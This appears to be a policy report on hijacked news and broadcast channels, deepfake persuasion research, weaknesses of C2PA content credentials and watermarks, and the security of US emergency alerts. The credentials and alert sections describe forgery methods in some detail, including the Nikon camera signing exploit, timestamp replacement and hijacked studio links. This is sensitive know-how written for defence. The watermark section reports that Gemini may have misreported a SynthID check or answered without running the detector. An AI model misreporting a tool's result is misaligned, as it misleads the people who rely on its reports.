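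The hijacks that came to light quickly paired a trusted source with an implausible claim. Most readers would have found an anonymous post announcing that Poland was about to mobilise 200,000 people absurd, and the Polish Press Agency's name was the main reason to take it seriously. The small effects that studies usually find may therefore understate how much a hijacked channel adds to the credibility of an outrageous claim. The evidence that sources matter more in such mismatches is not conclusive, because the researchers used the same ratings to measure a headline's plausibility and as the baseline for the change in belief. Chance errors in those ratings would produce some of the pattern by themselves.

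Smears may work even when people distrust the source. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, showed participants headlines about strangers. The headlines came from well-known German news sites that participants either trusted or distrusted. Participants judged the people in negative headlines more harshly whether or not they trusted the site.

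These experiments show the message to every participant, so they also leave out much of a trusted channel's advantage to an attacker, which is its reach. A real account has followers who would never have come across an anonymous post, and other newsrooms watch it for stories. Traberg and colleagues found that people judged false headlines more reliable after learning that earlier participants had believed them (d = 0.43 compared with no such information), although high counts of likes and reposts didn't raise belief. Learning that others believe a claim may be part of why circular reporting, as with the Chaudhry video, is persuasive.

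### Telling synthetic recordings from real ones

People rely more on the source when they can't judge the recording, and they mostly can't judge cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

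People who know a speaker well may be better at detecting a clone of that person's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports experiments with unfamiliar voices and cautions that a clone of a partner or friend may be less convincing. A head of state's voice falls between these cases, since millions of people know it, but only from broadcasts.

Familiarity with an accent may also help people spot deepfakes. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed British participants a deepfake of a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run, in either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, although the researchers had expected prejudice against the foreign accent to make the accusation less believable. Participants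 may have noticed flaws more easily in the British accent because they heard it every day. Familiarity may also have helped a Pakistani expert, who recognised the Chaudhry video as fake by its Urdu.

Viewers don't do much better with video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing an official who admits taking a bribe, then made a second version with another man's face swapped in. On average, viewers who saw no warning could not tell the two apart, rating the fake 0.27 and the genuine video 0.33 on a scale from −3 (definitely not a deepfake) to +3 (definitely one). The ratings date from April 2023, and video generators have improved a great deal since then.

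Even recent tests of video detection are hard to apply to ordinary viewing. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which collected 1,058 responses in the United States, and *Synthetic Realities* (2026) both used silent clips, half of them AI-generated. The silence hid clues such as poor lip-syncing, but participants also knew they were looking for AI, whereas someone scrolling through a ministry's posts has no reason to suspect any particular clip. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) used clips of public figures speaking, which is closer to the cases here, though again half of them were fake. Confidence is a poor safeguard, because *Sure Enough to Share?* found that people who overestimated their ability to spot AI video were more willing to share it.

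A case from Sudan suggests that many people don't look for signs of AI. On 15 March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted what he said was a recording of Sudan's army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, talking to a senior officer. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on Gould's post and found that only 10.3% raised the possibility of AI. Commenters mostly distrusted the post, but largely because it clashed with their politics. Some believed the recording and rejected only what Gould said about it. People who comment are more partisan than most, so other readers may have reasoned differently.

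### What a correction leaves behind

Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim without eliminating it. People keep using the claim in their reasoning even after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether this also happens with deepfakes in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Before watching a fake confession, some participants were told that the video was a deepfake (a specific warning) or only that deepfakes exist (a general warning). The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

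| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official admits a bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Official admits a bribe, genuine recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Vegan influencer admits eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Vegan influencer admits eating meat, genuine recording | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

Even after the specific warning, about half of viewers relied on a video they had just been told was fake. Some didn't believe the warning, but in each experiment, between 45% and 54% of the warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. Only about one in ten viewers reached that conclusion from a version in which noise covered the confession.

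One weakness is that the official and the influencer were fictional. Participants may have judged them like film characters, whose staged confessions still count as part of the story. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people each. Spearing and colleagues got a similar result with 1,250 participants in each of two experiments. Even when they combined a specific warning with a voiceover that described the accuser as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, the deepfake kept about half its effect on judgements of the politician's guilt. The warning reduced the deepfake's effect more when the voiceover presented her as a respected doctor. This is mildly encouraging for trusted figures, since a warning label may reduce belief more when a deepfake imitates a minister than when it imitates someone unknown.

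These warnings came before the video, but a hijacked outlet can only correct a message after people have seen it. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a theory that people build a mental account of an event and would rather keep a discredited part than leave a gap. Corrections therefore work better when they offer a replacement for the discredited part, though even then they rarely remove all of the misinformation's effect.

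Some false messages are harder to correct than others because the correction leaves a question unanswered. "There is no mobilisation" is enough on its own, because no event needs explaining. Retracting the accusation in the hit-and-run story leaves open who was driving. The Chaudhry video left a similar question open, because nobody had confirmed what had happened to the aircraft.

Damaging claims also tend to influence people for longer than flattering ones. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, corrections reduced the persuasive effects of positive and negative falsehoods by the same amount. This eliminated the effect of the positive falsehoods but not of the negative ones, which had initially moved opinion further.

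Outlets that recover from a takeover usually explain that they were hacked, but this may not make the correction more persuasive. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, compared a plain correction with ones that blamed the falsehood on deliberate deception or on an honest error, and found no evidence that either explanation helped. Outlets still have good reason to disclose a hack, because people need to know whether to distrust the channel's other recent posts.

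It is less clear whether the compromised outlet or someone else should issue the correction. The nearest evidence is from *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), which compared corrections from more and less reliable sources. Reliability made no difference for ordinary participants, but those the researchers had "inoculated" (prepared in advance to resist misinformation) relied on the falsehood less when a highly credible source corrected it. Ukraine 24 may have benefited from this effect in 2022, since it had warned viewers about a fake surrender before hackers put one in its ticker.

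A reliable source for a correction may be different from the source of the falsehood. An outlet's own correction reaches the people who saw the falsehood, while a government's denial may not. But after a takeover, the outlet's correction comes through the channel that has just misled them. It makes sense to issue corrections through both routes, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did when it used its chair's account and then its own to deny the false bitcoin post.

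### The liar's dividend

If convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians, then read an invented response from that politician. Some responses exploited general confusion by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others accused opponents of making the story up, which gave supporters a reason to rally behind the politician.

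When the scandal was reported in text, both kinds of response raised support for the politician across party lines, and did so more than silence or an apology. They were at least as effective as a simple denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the story at all rather than from mentioning fakes. The claims didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal, which suggests that some people backed the politician without being persuaded that the story was false. When the scandal was shown on video, the claims were largely ineffective, although accusing opponents worked in one of the two video studies.

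*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a liar's dividend for video, meaning that a politician can benefit when genuine footage is dismissed as fake. The study showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read that the footage was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

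The gap is large, but it is measured against an apology, which confirms the allegation. A politician who had kept quiet might have done as well as one who lied. In the statistical analysis, only about a sixth of the advantage came through viewers' belief that the footage was manipulated, and the rest may reflect the damage done by admitting fault. Still, reading the false claim made people rate the genuine video as more likely to be manipulated.

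Clark and Lewandowsky also tested false warnings on genuine recordings. When a warning wrongly labelled the real bribe confession a deepfake, the share of viewers who relied on the confession to judge the official guilty fell from 90% to 66%. For the real meat-eating confession, the drop was small and not statistically significant. The warning seemed to come from the platform rather than the accused, which probably made it more believable than a politician's own denial.

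The liar's dividend is well supported for text but uncertain for video. Schiff and colleagues finished their video studies by 2023 and Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, when fewer people had seen a convincing fake. The claim that a real video is fake has probably become more plausible since then.

Owners of trusted channels can instead blame hackers for a post they regret, and outsiders can't see the login records that would show whether this is true. The experiments above tested claims that evidence was fabricated, so they don't measure how well a false claim of hacking works.

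### Trust in the outlet after a takeover

Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of fakery didn't generally reduce trust in the media, and Grohmann and colleagues found the same. In the German study, people who thought the genuine footage was manipulated did trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust may have come first and made them suspicious of the video.

Both studies asked about the media in general, and none of the experiments described here followed a particular outlet's audience after a real takeover or relay. That would require surveying, for example, Ukraine 24's viewers before and after the breach, along with viewers of a similar channel that hackers had left alone. Audiences might also respond differently to a hacked outlet, which is a victim, than to one that airs an unchecked clip, which they can reasonably blame for the error. In Spearing and colleagues'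 study, participants who saw the deepfake warning also put less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness, which suggests that doubt can spread to neighbouring material.

Laboratory experiments may overstate or understate the effect a false message would have in a real takeover. Vaccari and colleagues kept participants on the message for at least 30 seconds, and Spearing and colleagues displayed their warning alone on the screen for five seconds. Few people give a post or its label that much attention. Participants also saw one message in isolation, without a presenter denying it on air or a colleague asking whether they had heard the news.

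Average belief may also be the wrong measure for some attacks. Bitcoin's price jumped after the false SEC post because some traders bought within minutes, and a false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account briefly sank American share prices in 2013. Neither price move required most readers to believe the message. An average shift of 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 is therefore a poor guide to how a small group that acts quickly will respond.

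## Signed media and watermarks when the signer cannot be trusted

Viewers who can't tell a synthetic video from a real one need another way to check it. A verified badge applies to an account, so it is lost when somebody copies the video to another site. Content Credentials attach evidence of a video's origin to the file itself. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in C2PA, the coalition that writes the standard, and several camera makers have built it into their products.

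### How Content Credentials work

Suppose the interior ministry films the northern border crossing and wants people to be able to check the video. Its software first computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes. It then writes a manifest, a record containing the hash and statements about the file, such as which camera recorded it and whether anyone used AI. Finally, it signs the manifest with the ministry's private key and attaches the signature and a certificate. In the certificate, an issuer that has checked the ministry's identity confirms that the matching public key belongs to the ministry.

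Anyone can then run the file through a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, uses the public key to test the signature, and follows the certificate to its issuer, which must be on a list of trusted issuers (the trust anchor). If every step succeeds, the tool displays the manifest's statements.

As with any digital signature, this proves that someone with access to the ministry's key signed this record and that the signed parts of the file haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the barriers were down. The ministry's staff could generate the footage and write in the manifest that a camera had recorded it, and the file would still pass every step. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that a manifest that passes can still contain "arbitrary attestations".

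Credentials are also easy to lose. Many platforms recompress what users upload, which changes the bytes, so the hash no longer matches. C2PA is not designed to stop anyone from deleting the manifest. Most files online have no credentials, so a file without them doesn't stand out.

### Tampering before and after the signature

A signature exposes only changes made after signing. Signed media would therefore have made some of the hijacks that carried false announcements much harder, but left others just as easy.

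The fake Putin address may have entered the signal after it left the broadcaster Mir. In January 2026, C2PA released version 2.3 of its standard, which extended Content Credentials to live video. If a station signs its programmes in the studio and viewers' devices reject anything unsigned, an attacker who breaks in after that point needs the station's signing key as well as its frequency. But ordinary radios and older televisions can't check signatures, and many people would rely on them in an emergency.

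The attackers who published a false mobilisation order through the Polish Press Agency used an employee's login to get into its publishing system. If that system had signed every dispatch automatically, the false order would have carried a valid signature. Signing would have helped only if it required something the attackers hadn't stolen, such as a key on a device that stays with the duty editor. That requirement would slow down every urgent story, which is a serious drawback for a news agency.

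Signatures help editors spot a relayed fake only when the supposed source routinely signs its material. The Chaudhry clip carried no proof that it came from the Pakistani military, but few editors would have found that odd unless the military routinely signed its videos. A signature from a channel that aired the clip would have been valid, but it would have shown only that the channel aired it.

### The Nikon Z6III

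On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon presented the feature as a way to protect people in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. Registered owners could load a signing certificate onto the camera through the company's cloud service.

About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a serious flaw. The camera can overlay a new exposure on a picture already stored on the memory card. Horshack supplied a picture from a second camera that had no certificate, then took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so that it added only a black frame. The certified camera signed the combination, and the result, which read "Hacked by Horshack!", passed an online checking tool.

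Later in September, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces his explanation that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. The colours were wrong because his conversion software was crude, but he expected that could be fixed.

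Horshack's method worked because the camera signed the output of its image processor without checking that the input came from its own sensor. The key, signature and certificate all worked as designed. Any signing device can fail this way if outside material can reach the signing step, and the result resembles a relay.

Photographing a screen is a milder version of the same trick, since the camera did capture the light it recorded. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* argues that such pictures aren't much of a threat because a news photograph's credibility also depends on who took it and where. The argument holds for a well-known agency photographer outside the White House, but not for a stranger who claims to have witnessed an explosion. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen, but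 as of December 2026 it covers still images only. The check would probably catch a file inserted from a memory card only if the depth information had to match the picture the camera signed.

More recent evidence points to a problem wider than early faults in Nikon's feature, which was officially a beta. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme.

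### Revoking Nikon's certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It added that credentials on pictures from those weeks "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack, but invalidating every certificate was reasonable because nobody could tell from a signature whether its owner had used the flaw.

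Suspending the service had not been enough. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. A forger would not connect it. Only revocation, the announcement that a certificate must no longer be trusted, could work against an uncooperative owner, and it works only if verification tools check for the announcement.

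By default, the available tools did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. Horshack's forged pictures passed under the default settings and failed when he forced a tool to check for revocation. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic. Nikon could not change other organisations' tools, but heise online reports that the company switched off its own verification page for all its cameras. The standard does provide for worldwide revocation of certificates, which heise online doubted, but checking for it is optional.

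The feature was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The forgeries seem to have done little harm, mainly because few people were using Content Credentials to judge news photographs. The flaw could have been serious if newsrooms had already been accepting signed pictures without further checks.

### Two approved tools, two answers

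Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined the standard, the certification programme and several checking tools. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Neal Krawetz runs a photo forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. Another member works for the US National Security Agency.

The researchers ran Horshack's AI image through two tools that C2PA had approved. Adobe's Inspect accepted the signature and Verifieddit rejected it. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a journalist using Verifieddit would have got the right answer without learning why, and a colleague relying on Adobe's equally official tool could have disagreed.

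The summary's dates for this episode are inconsistent. It places Nikon's revocation in November 2025 and says Adobe's tool still accepted the signature more than six months later, but it is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after even 1 November. Nikon's email went out in the days before 22 September, and Horshack's forgeries were already failing forced checks by then. Counting from September gives about seven months, so November is probably a mistake, and the finding that Adobe's tool accepted the signature more than six months after revocation still holds.

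C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. The standard allows a tool to ask a certificate's issuer whether the certificate is still valid, but the issuer then learns that someone is examining a file from that signer, which could be dangerous if the file is a dissident's video. The standard forbids tools from instead downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy better than direct queries do. If they are right, C2PA could address its privacy concern by allowing the lists, without making the checks optional.

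### Signatures that outlive or lose their validity

A revoked certificate doesn't always discredit everything its owner signed. If a thief steals a newspaper's key in June, the pictures the newspaper signed in March are still genuine. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence, makes this point and recommends recording when each check took place and the certificate's status at the time. For similar reasons, C2PA's security guidance for an earlier version of the standard lets manifests remain valid indefinitely, even after the certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it.

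This works only if checkers can trust the dates. Otherwise they must either accept what the thief signed in July or reject the newspaper's whole archive. A device's clock is easy to change, so signers can send the signature to an outside timestamp service, which certifies that it existed at a given time.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone could remove this timestamp and attach another without any checker noticing. The signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed material refers to the timestamp. An honest service stamps the current time, so a replacement should normally be later than the original, which could make an old picture of an explosion look like today's news. Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* showed in October 2026 that backdating was also possible, since an altered image could still pass with a trusted timestamp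 from before the alteration.

Signers can also leave parts of a file outside the signature, for example so that people can later delete their location for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the recorded location of a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which had left that information unprotected. An approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. Location may be the most important fact about a picture of troops or a border crossing.

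Genuine official material can also fail verification. Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections, ran a pilot that attached Content Credentials to images. One image passed in January 2025 but failed a year later in Adobe's tool and another widely used one, although nobody had altered the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They point out that US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential can become useless while the office must still keep the record. They show only one of the Arizona images, so it isn't clear how many others have the same problem.

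A voter who checked that image in 2026 would have had trouble telling an expired credential from a sign of tampering. Several results have both an innocent and a deceptive explanation:

| Result of the check | Innocent explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | The camera never added any, or a platform removed them | Someone deleted them to hide the file's origin |
| Valid signature | The file is what the signer says it is | The signer lied, a thief had the key, or the device signed outside material |
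| Revoked certificate | An honest owner signed the file before the problem arose | A forger signed it with a compromised key or camera |
| Signature no longer passes | The certificate expired | Someone altered the file |

Tools could distinguish some of these cases by showing the reason for a result. A picture editor would learn far more from "Nikon revoked this certificate in September 2025" than from "invalid".

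### What has changed in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until it is fixed. Their wording has become harsher. In February, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which announced a talk by two of them, acknowledged that the standard achieves its limited goal of making tampering with a manifest's statements detectable. The April summary says it achieves none of its claimed goals. The difference probably depends largely on whether one counts signers with compromised keys. The cryptography still detects tampering when a key is stolen, but this helps little if a tool keeps accepting new files that the thief signs.

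C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the study, but it did revise the standard. Its announcement of version 2.3 mentions changes to how tools validate files and detect tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues say that this version and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones.

Version 2.3 also allows a certificate to record how secure the signing environment was. A checking tool could then present a signature from a well-protected data centre as stronger evidence than one from a camera with weak defences. This is a sensible response to the Nikon case, but it requires people to trust whoever assigns the rating. Golaszewski and colleagues say the certification programme relies mostly on companies' reports about their own products and doesn't inspect their code, and Google's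 app already had the top rating when Buchanan published the signed AI image.

### The watermark on the White House photograph

A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it usually survives recompression and the removal of a file's metadata. Google's watermark, SynthID, marks material that Google's AI tools have made or altered.

Watermarks can't show whether a picture is deceptive. At best, finding SynthID shows that a Google tool was used on the picture, perhaps only to remove a speck of dust. Its absence shows even less, because the picture may have been made with another company's tool or with freely available software that adds no watermark. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the most robust watermarks.

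These limits mattered in January 2026, when people wanted to know how the White House had altered a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The Intercept, an American news site, asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check the picture for SynthID. The first answer was that Google's AI had probably been used on it, but later checks gave contradictory answers.

It isn't clear why the answers differed. Gemini is a language model that passes on the result of a separate detector, so it may have misreported the result or answered without running the detector. A slightly different copy of the picture might also have produced a weaker signal. Readers couldn't tell which answer was right. People could know the photograph had been altered without the watermark. The watermark might have shown which tool the White House used, but it didn't do so reliably.

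If anyone can query a watermark detector without limit, a forger can keep adjusting a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate secret keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone. They also recommend giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that could mislead the public.

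When a file carries no marks, the fallback is software that looks for general traces of AI. Microsoft's team says its own detectors are roughly 95% accurate when it knows the generator and nobody is trying to fool them. Deliberate attacks have pushed some detectors below 30% accuracy. Young and colleagues note that people will trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes will do more damage.

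### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Engineers often recommend using signatures and watermarks together, because a watermark can survive when a platform strips the signed record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two can contradict each other without any tool detecting the conflict.

Researchers generated 500 images with an AI model and hid Meta's Pixel Seal watermark in each one. They then signed the images with two different manifests, an honest one that named the AI model and a misleading one that described the picture as the product of photo-editing software and left out its AI origin. Content Credentials Verify, a public verification tool, did not check for the watermark and presented the same image as AI-generated or human-edited depending on which manifest it carried.

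Nemecek and colleagues say the standard permits this omission. But C2PA's implementation guidance specifies what a signer must declare about how a file was made, so the misleading manifest may break the rules instead of exploiting a gap in them. In practice this makes little difference, because a tool that reads only the manifest can't detect that anything is missing.

They propose reading both signals and comparing them. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits in an image, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if their software recovered at least 75% of the bits correctly. Guessing would get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 192 bits is eight standard deviations above chance, so false alarms should be extremely rare if the errors are independent. The software recovered 99.9% of the bits from watermarked images on average, and about 90% in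 the worst case after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 test files correctly.

That perfect score comes from easy conditions. The researchers added the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for, whereas a newsroom would need detectors from every major AI company. Nobody in the experiment tried to remove the watermark. If someone had removed it, only the misleading signature would have been left, and the joint check would have classed the file as authentic. The checking tool also flagged the certificate's issuer as unrecognised, because the team had made its own certificate. A forger with a trusted certificate would presumably avoid that warning, though the experiment didn't test this.

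A contradiction between the signature and the watermark doesn't prove bad faith. A photographer could produce one by cleaning up a real picture with an AI tool and then exporting it from ordinary editing software. A picture desk that finds a contradiction should ask for the original file.

### Making real footage look fake

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. To discredit a real photograph, an attacker can use an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool truthfully records that AI altered the picture, and a platform that shows only a short "AI-modified" label makes the whole scene look suspect.

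This could strengthen the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a genuine recording could point to a platform's label, which viewers might find more convincing than a denial. Clark and Lewandowsky's false deepfake warning similarly weakened the effect of a genuine bribe confession. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show a small copy of the original and mark the changed area. A viewer who sees that AI only touched up a patch of sky can then ignore the label.

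In the opposite attack, someone signs an AI image with a certificate stolen from a real device and declares that a camera captured it. A good tool will reject the file if somebody has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. The Nikon case suggests that neither condition is safe to assume.

Young and colleagues also considered files with a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a code that stays similar after small edits) stored in a database. They found that only 20 of the 60 possible combinations of results justify high confidence, and none of the 20 relies on a watermark or fingerprint alone. In those 20, either the manifest is intact and its hash matches the file, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches.

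These results assume that a company generates and signs the file in a protected data centre whose administrators want the system to work. An ordinary offline camera doesn't meet this assumption, because its owner controls it and may be the attacker. The method is therefore better suited to AI companies that label their own output than to newsrooms that want to prove a photograph is real. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and runs such data centres, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Nikon and Pixel forgeries support it. The assumption about administrators also fails when the system's owner is the source of the falsehood, because a government that runs its own signing service can sign a fabricated video even in a secure data centre.

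Young and colleagues recommend that tools show the public only high-confidence results. That would avoid many confusing labels, but it would leave most genuine material unmarked, including footage from witnesses with old phones or no internet connection. They accept that people may grow suspicious of anything unsigned as credentials become common. They also note that California will require large platforms to disclose certain origin data from January 2027, and warn that such rules could lead platforms to display ordinary metadata that anyone can edit.

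In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of the British government's own material. The credentials could help someone who finds a copy of an official video on an unfamiliar account check whether the government made it. They will do less if an attacker seizes a department's account and posts a fabricated video, because the attacker can leave the credentials out. Followers would notice the omission only if they knew that the department signed every video it published, which they can't learn from a trial that covers only some of the material.

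## Government denials, warnings and emergency alerts

Viewers have to notice when an official video lacks a signature, but some emergency alert equipment checks signatures automatically and discards forgeries before anyone hears them. People told to take shelter have little time to compare sources, so the equipment has to do most of the checking.

### How an alert reaches a radio or a phone

In the United States, more than 2,000 federal, state, tribal and local authorities send alerts through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the disaster agency FEMA runs. A county emergency manager writes the warning, marks the area it covers and signs it with the office's key. IPAWS, which holds the public keys of all these authorities, adds its own signature and passes the alert on. Radio, television, cable and satellite companies then carry it through the Emergency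 Alert System, and phone companies send it to handsets as a Wireless Emergency Alert, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies.

When a radio station receives an alert over the internet, its alerting device checks the IPAWS signature and, under a 2018 rule, must reject the alert if the signature is invalid. But the station may still broadcast an unsigned alert, which the FCC allowed because many state and local systems weren't yet signing theirs. A forger who can get a message into a feed the device monitors would therefore do better to omit the signature than to fake one.

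The FCC has kept the older method because it still works when a disaster knocks out internet and mobile service. Stations monitor one another's broadcasts for a burst of coded tones that give the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the area matches its own, a station's device rebroadcasts the alert, and the next station picks it up. The tones are not digitally signed, so each device relies on the station it monitors being controlled by honest people.

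| Step | What the receiving side checks | How a false alert got through, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to IPAWS | The sender's signature | An authorised officer sent one by mistake (Hawaii, 2018) |
| IPAWS to a station, by internet | The IPAWS signature | Stations may still accept unsigned alerts from other systems |
| Station to station, over the air | Format and area of the tones | A hijacked station could set off the stations that monitor it |
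| Studio to transmitter | Often only a password | Hijackers replaced the station's sound (Texas and Virginia, 2025) |
| Mobile mast to phone | Nothing | Researchers displayed forged alerts in a laboratory |

### The hijacked stations

In February 2013, television viewers in several American states saw an alert warning that the dead were "rising from their graves". The attackers had reached alerting equipment that still had its default password, according to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). Cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, later received a false warning of a "radiological hazard" after a similar intrusion. This message was more worrying because viewers couldn't dismiss it as absurd.

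Within three days in late November 2025, attackers took over KFNC, a sports radio station serving Houston, and WRIQ, a public radio station serving Richmond, Virginia. Listeners heard fake alert tones followed by a song with racist lyrics, Media Confidential (2025) reported. The attackers had exploited the link that carries a station's programme from its studio to its transmitter. The Michigan Association of Broadcasters (2025) explains that intruders often find poorly secured link devices made by Barix and reconfigure them to receive their own audio.

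Both stations were running on backup equipment. KFNC was using a reserve transmitter site, and WRIQ's reserve audio source had switched on automatically after detecting silence. Stations rarely use such equipment, so they may be slower to notice that it is poorly protected. In Houston, staff shut off the hijacked feed and restored normal programming within the hour, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025).

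The song made the 2025 hijacking obvious, and nothing indicates that the hijackers used AI. The fake Putin address of 2023 better shows what someone could do with the same access and a plausible script. In an American alert, a spoken message follows the coded tones, and nothing ties the voice to the authority that supposedly issued the warning. An attacker could play correctly coded tones and then a clone of the governor's voice ordering an evacuation, and other stations' devices might relay it automatically. The FCC has asked whether the spoken message could still be manipulated even if the tones carried a digital signature.

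### What the regulator changed in 2026

Radio Ink's *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* reported that the FCC's three commissioners voted unanimously in June 2026 to make basic security compulsory. Stations must replace default passwords with unique ones of at least 15 characters, install security updates promptly and put their equipment behind a firewall. The rules cover both alerting devices and studio links, and stations have 60 days from official publication to comply. The FCC estimated that compliance would cost no more than $26 million a year across about 25,800 companies and stations, or roughly $1,000 each.

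The FCC had been recommending such steps since at least 2020. In its 2023 nationwide test, about 23% of alerting devices ran outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates. REC Networks, a group that advises small radio stations, found 730 servers that exposed a device's login page to the internet. Some small stations told the FCC they had almost no money for computer security, but the commissioners refused to exempt them, partly because a false alert on one station can spread to others.

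At the same time, the FCC dropped a much broader 2022 proposal that would have required stations to use multi-factor authentication where applicable and to report break-ins. Broadcasters had objected to the cost of the security plans it would also have required, and the FCC preferred to wait for another agency's general rules on reporting. The new rules would probably have stopped the hijacks of 2013 and 2025. They offer less protection against an intruder who steals a strong password with malware, as happened at the Polish Press Agency, although a well-configured firewall should block logins from unfamiliar devices.

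The FCC also proposed that stations reject any internet alert without a valid signature. The main objection is that a faulty check could block a real warning. But only 23 of 20,682 participants in the 2023 test, about one in 900, reported trouble with the signature, so the proposal looks sensible.

Signing the tones is harder because they carry data slowly. An advisory committee calculated in 2018 that a typical signature, sent twice, would add 8.6 seconds to an alert. Every station that relays the alert would have to sign it again, so a chain of five stations could add about 43 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for a flood warning, but it could make an earthquake warning useless. Each device would also need up-to-date certificates for every station it might receive. It would normally fetch them over the internet, but the older method is supposed to work without the internet.

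### Forged alerts on phones

None of the new security rules covers phone alerts. The signature that protects an alert on its way to the phone company doesn't reach the handset, and the handset displays any properly formatted warning from the mast it is using. The international standard requires phones to show alerts without first authenticating the network, so that warnings also reach people with no valid subscription.

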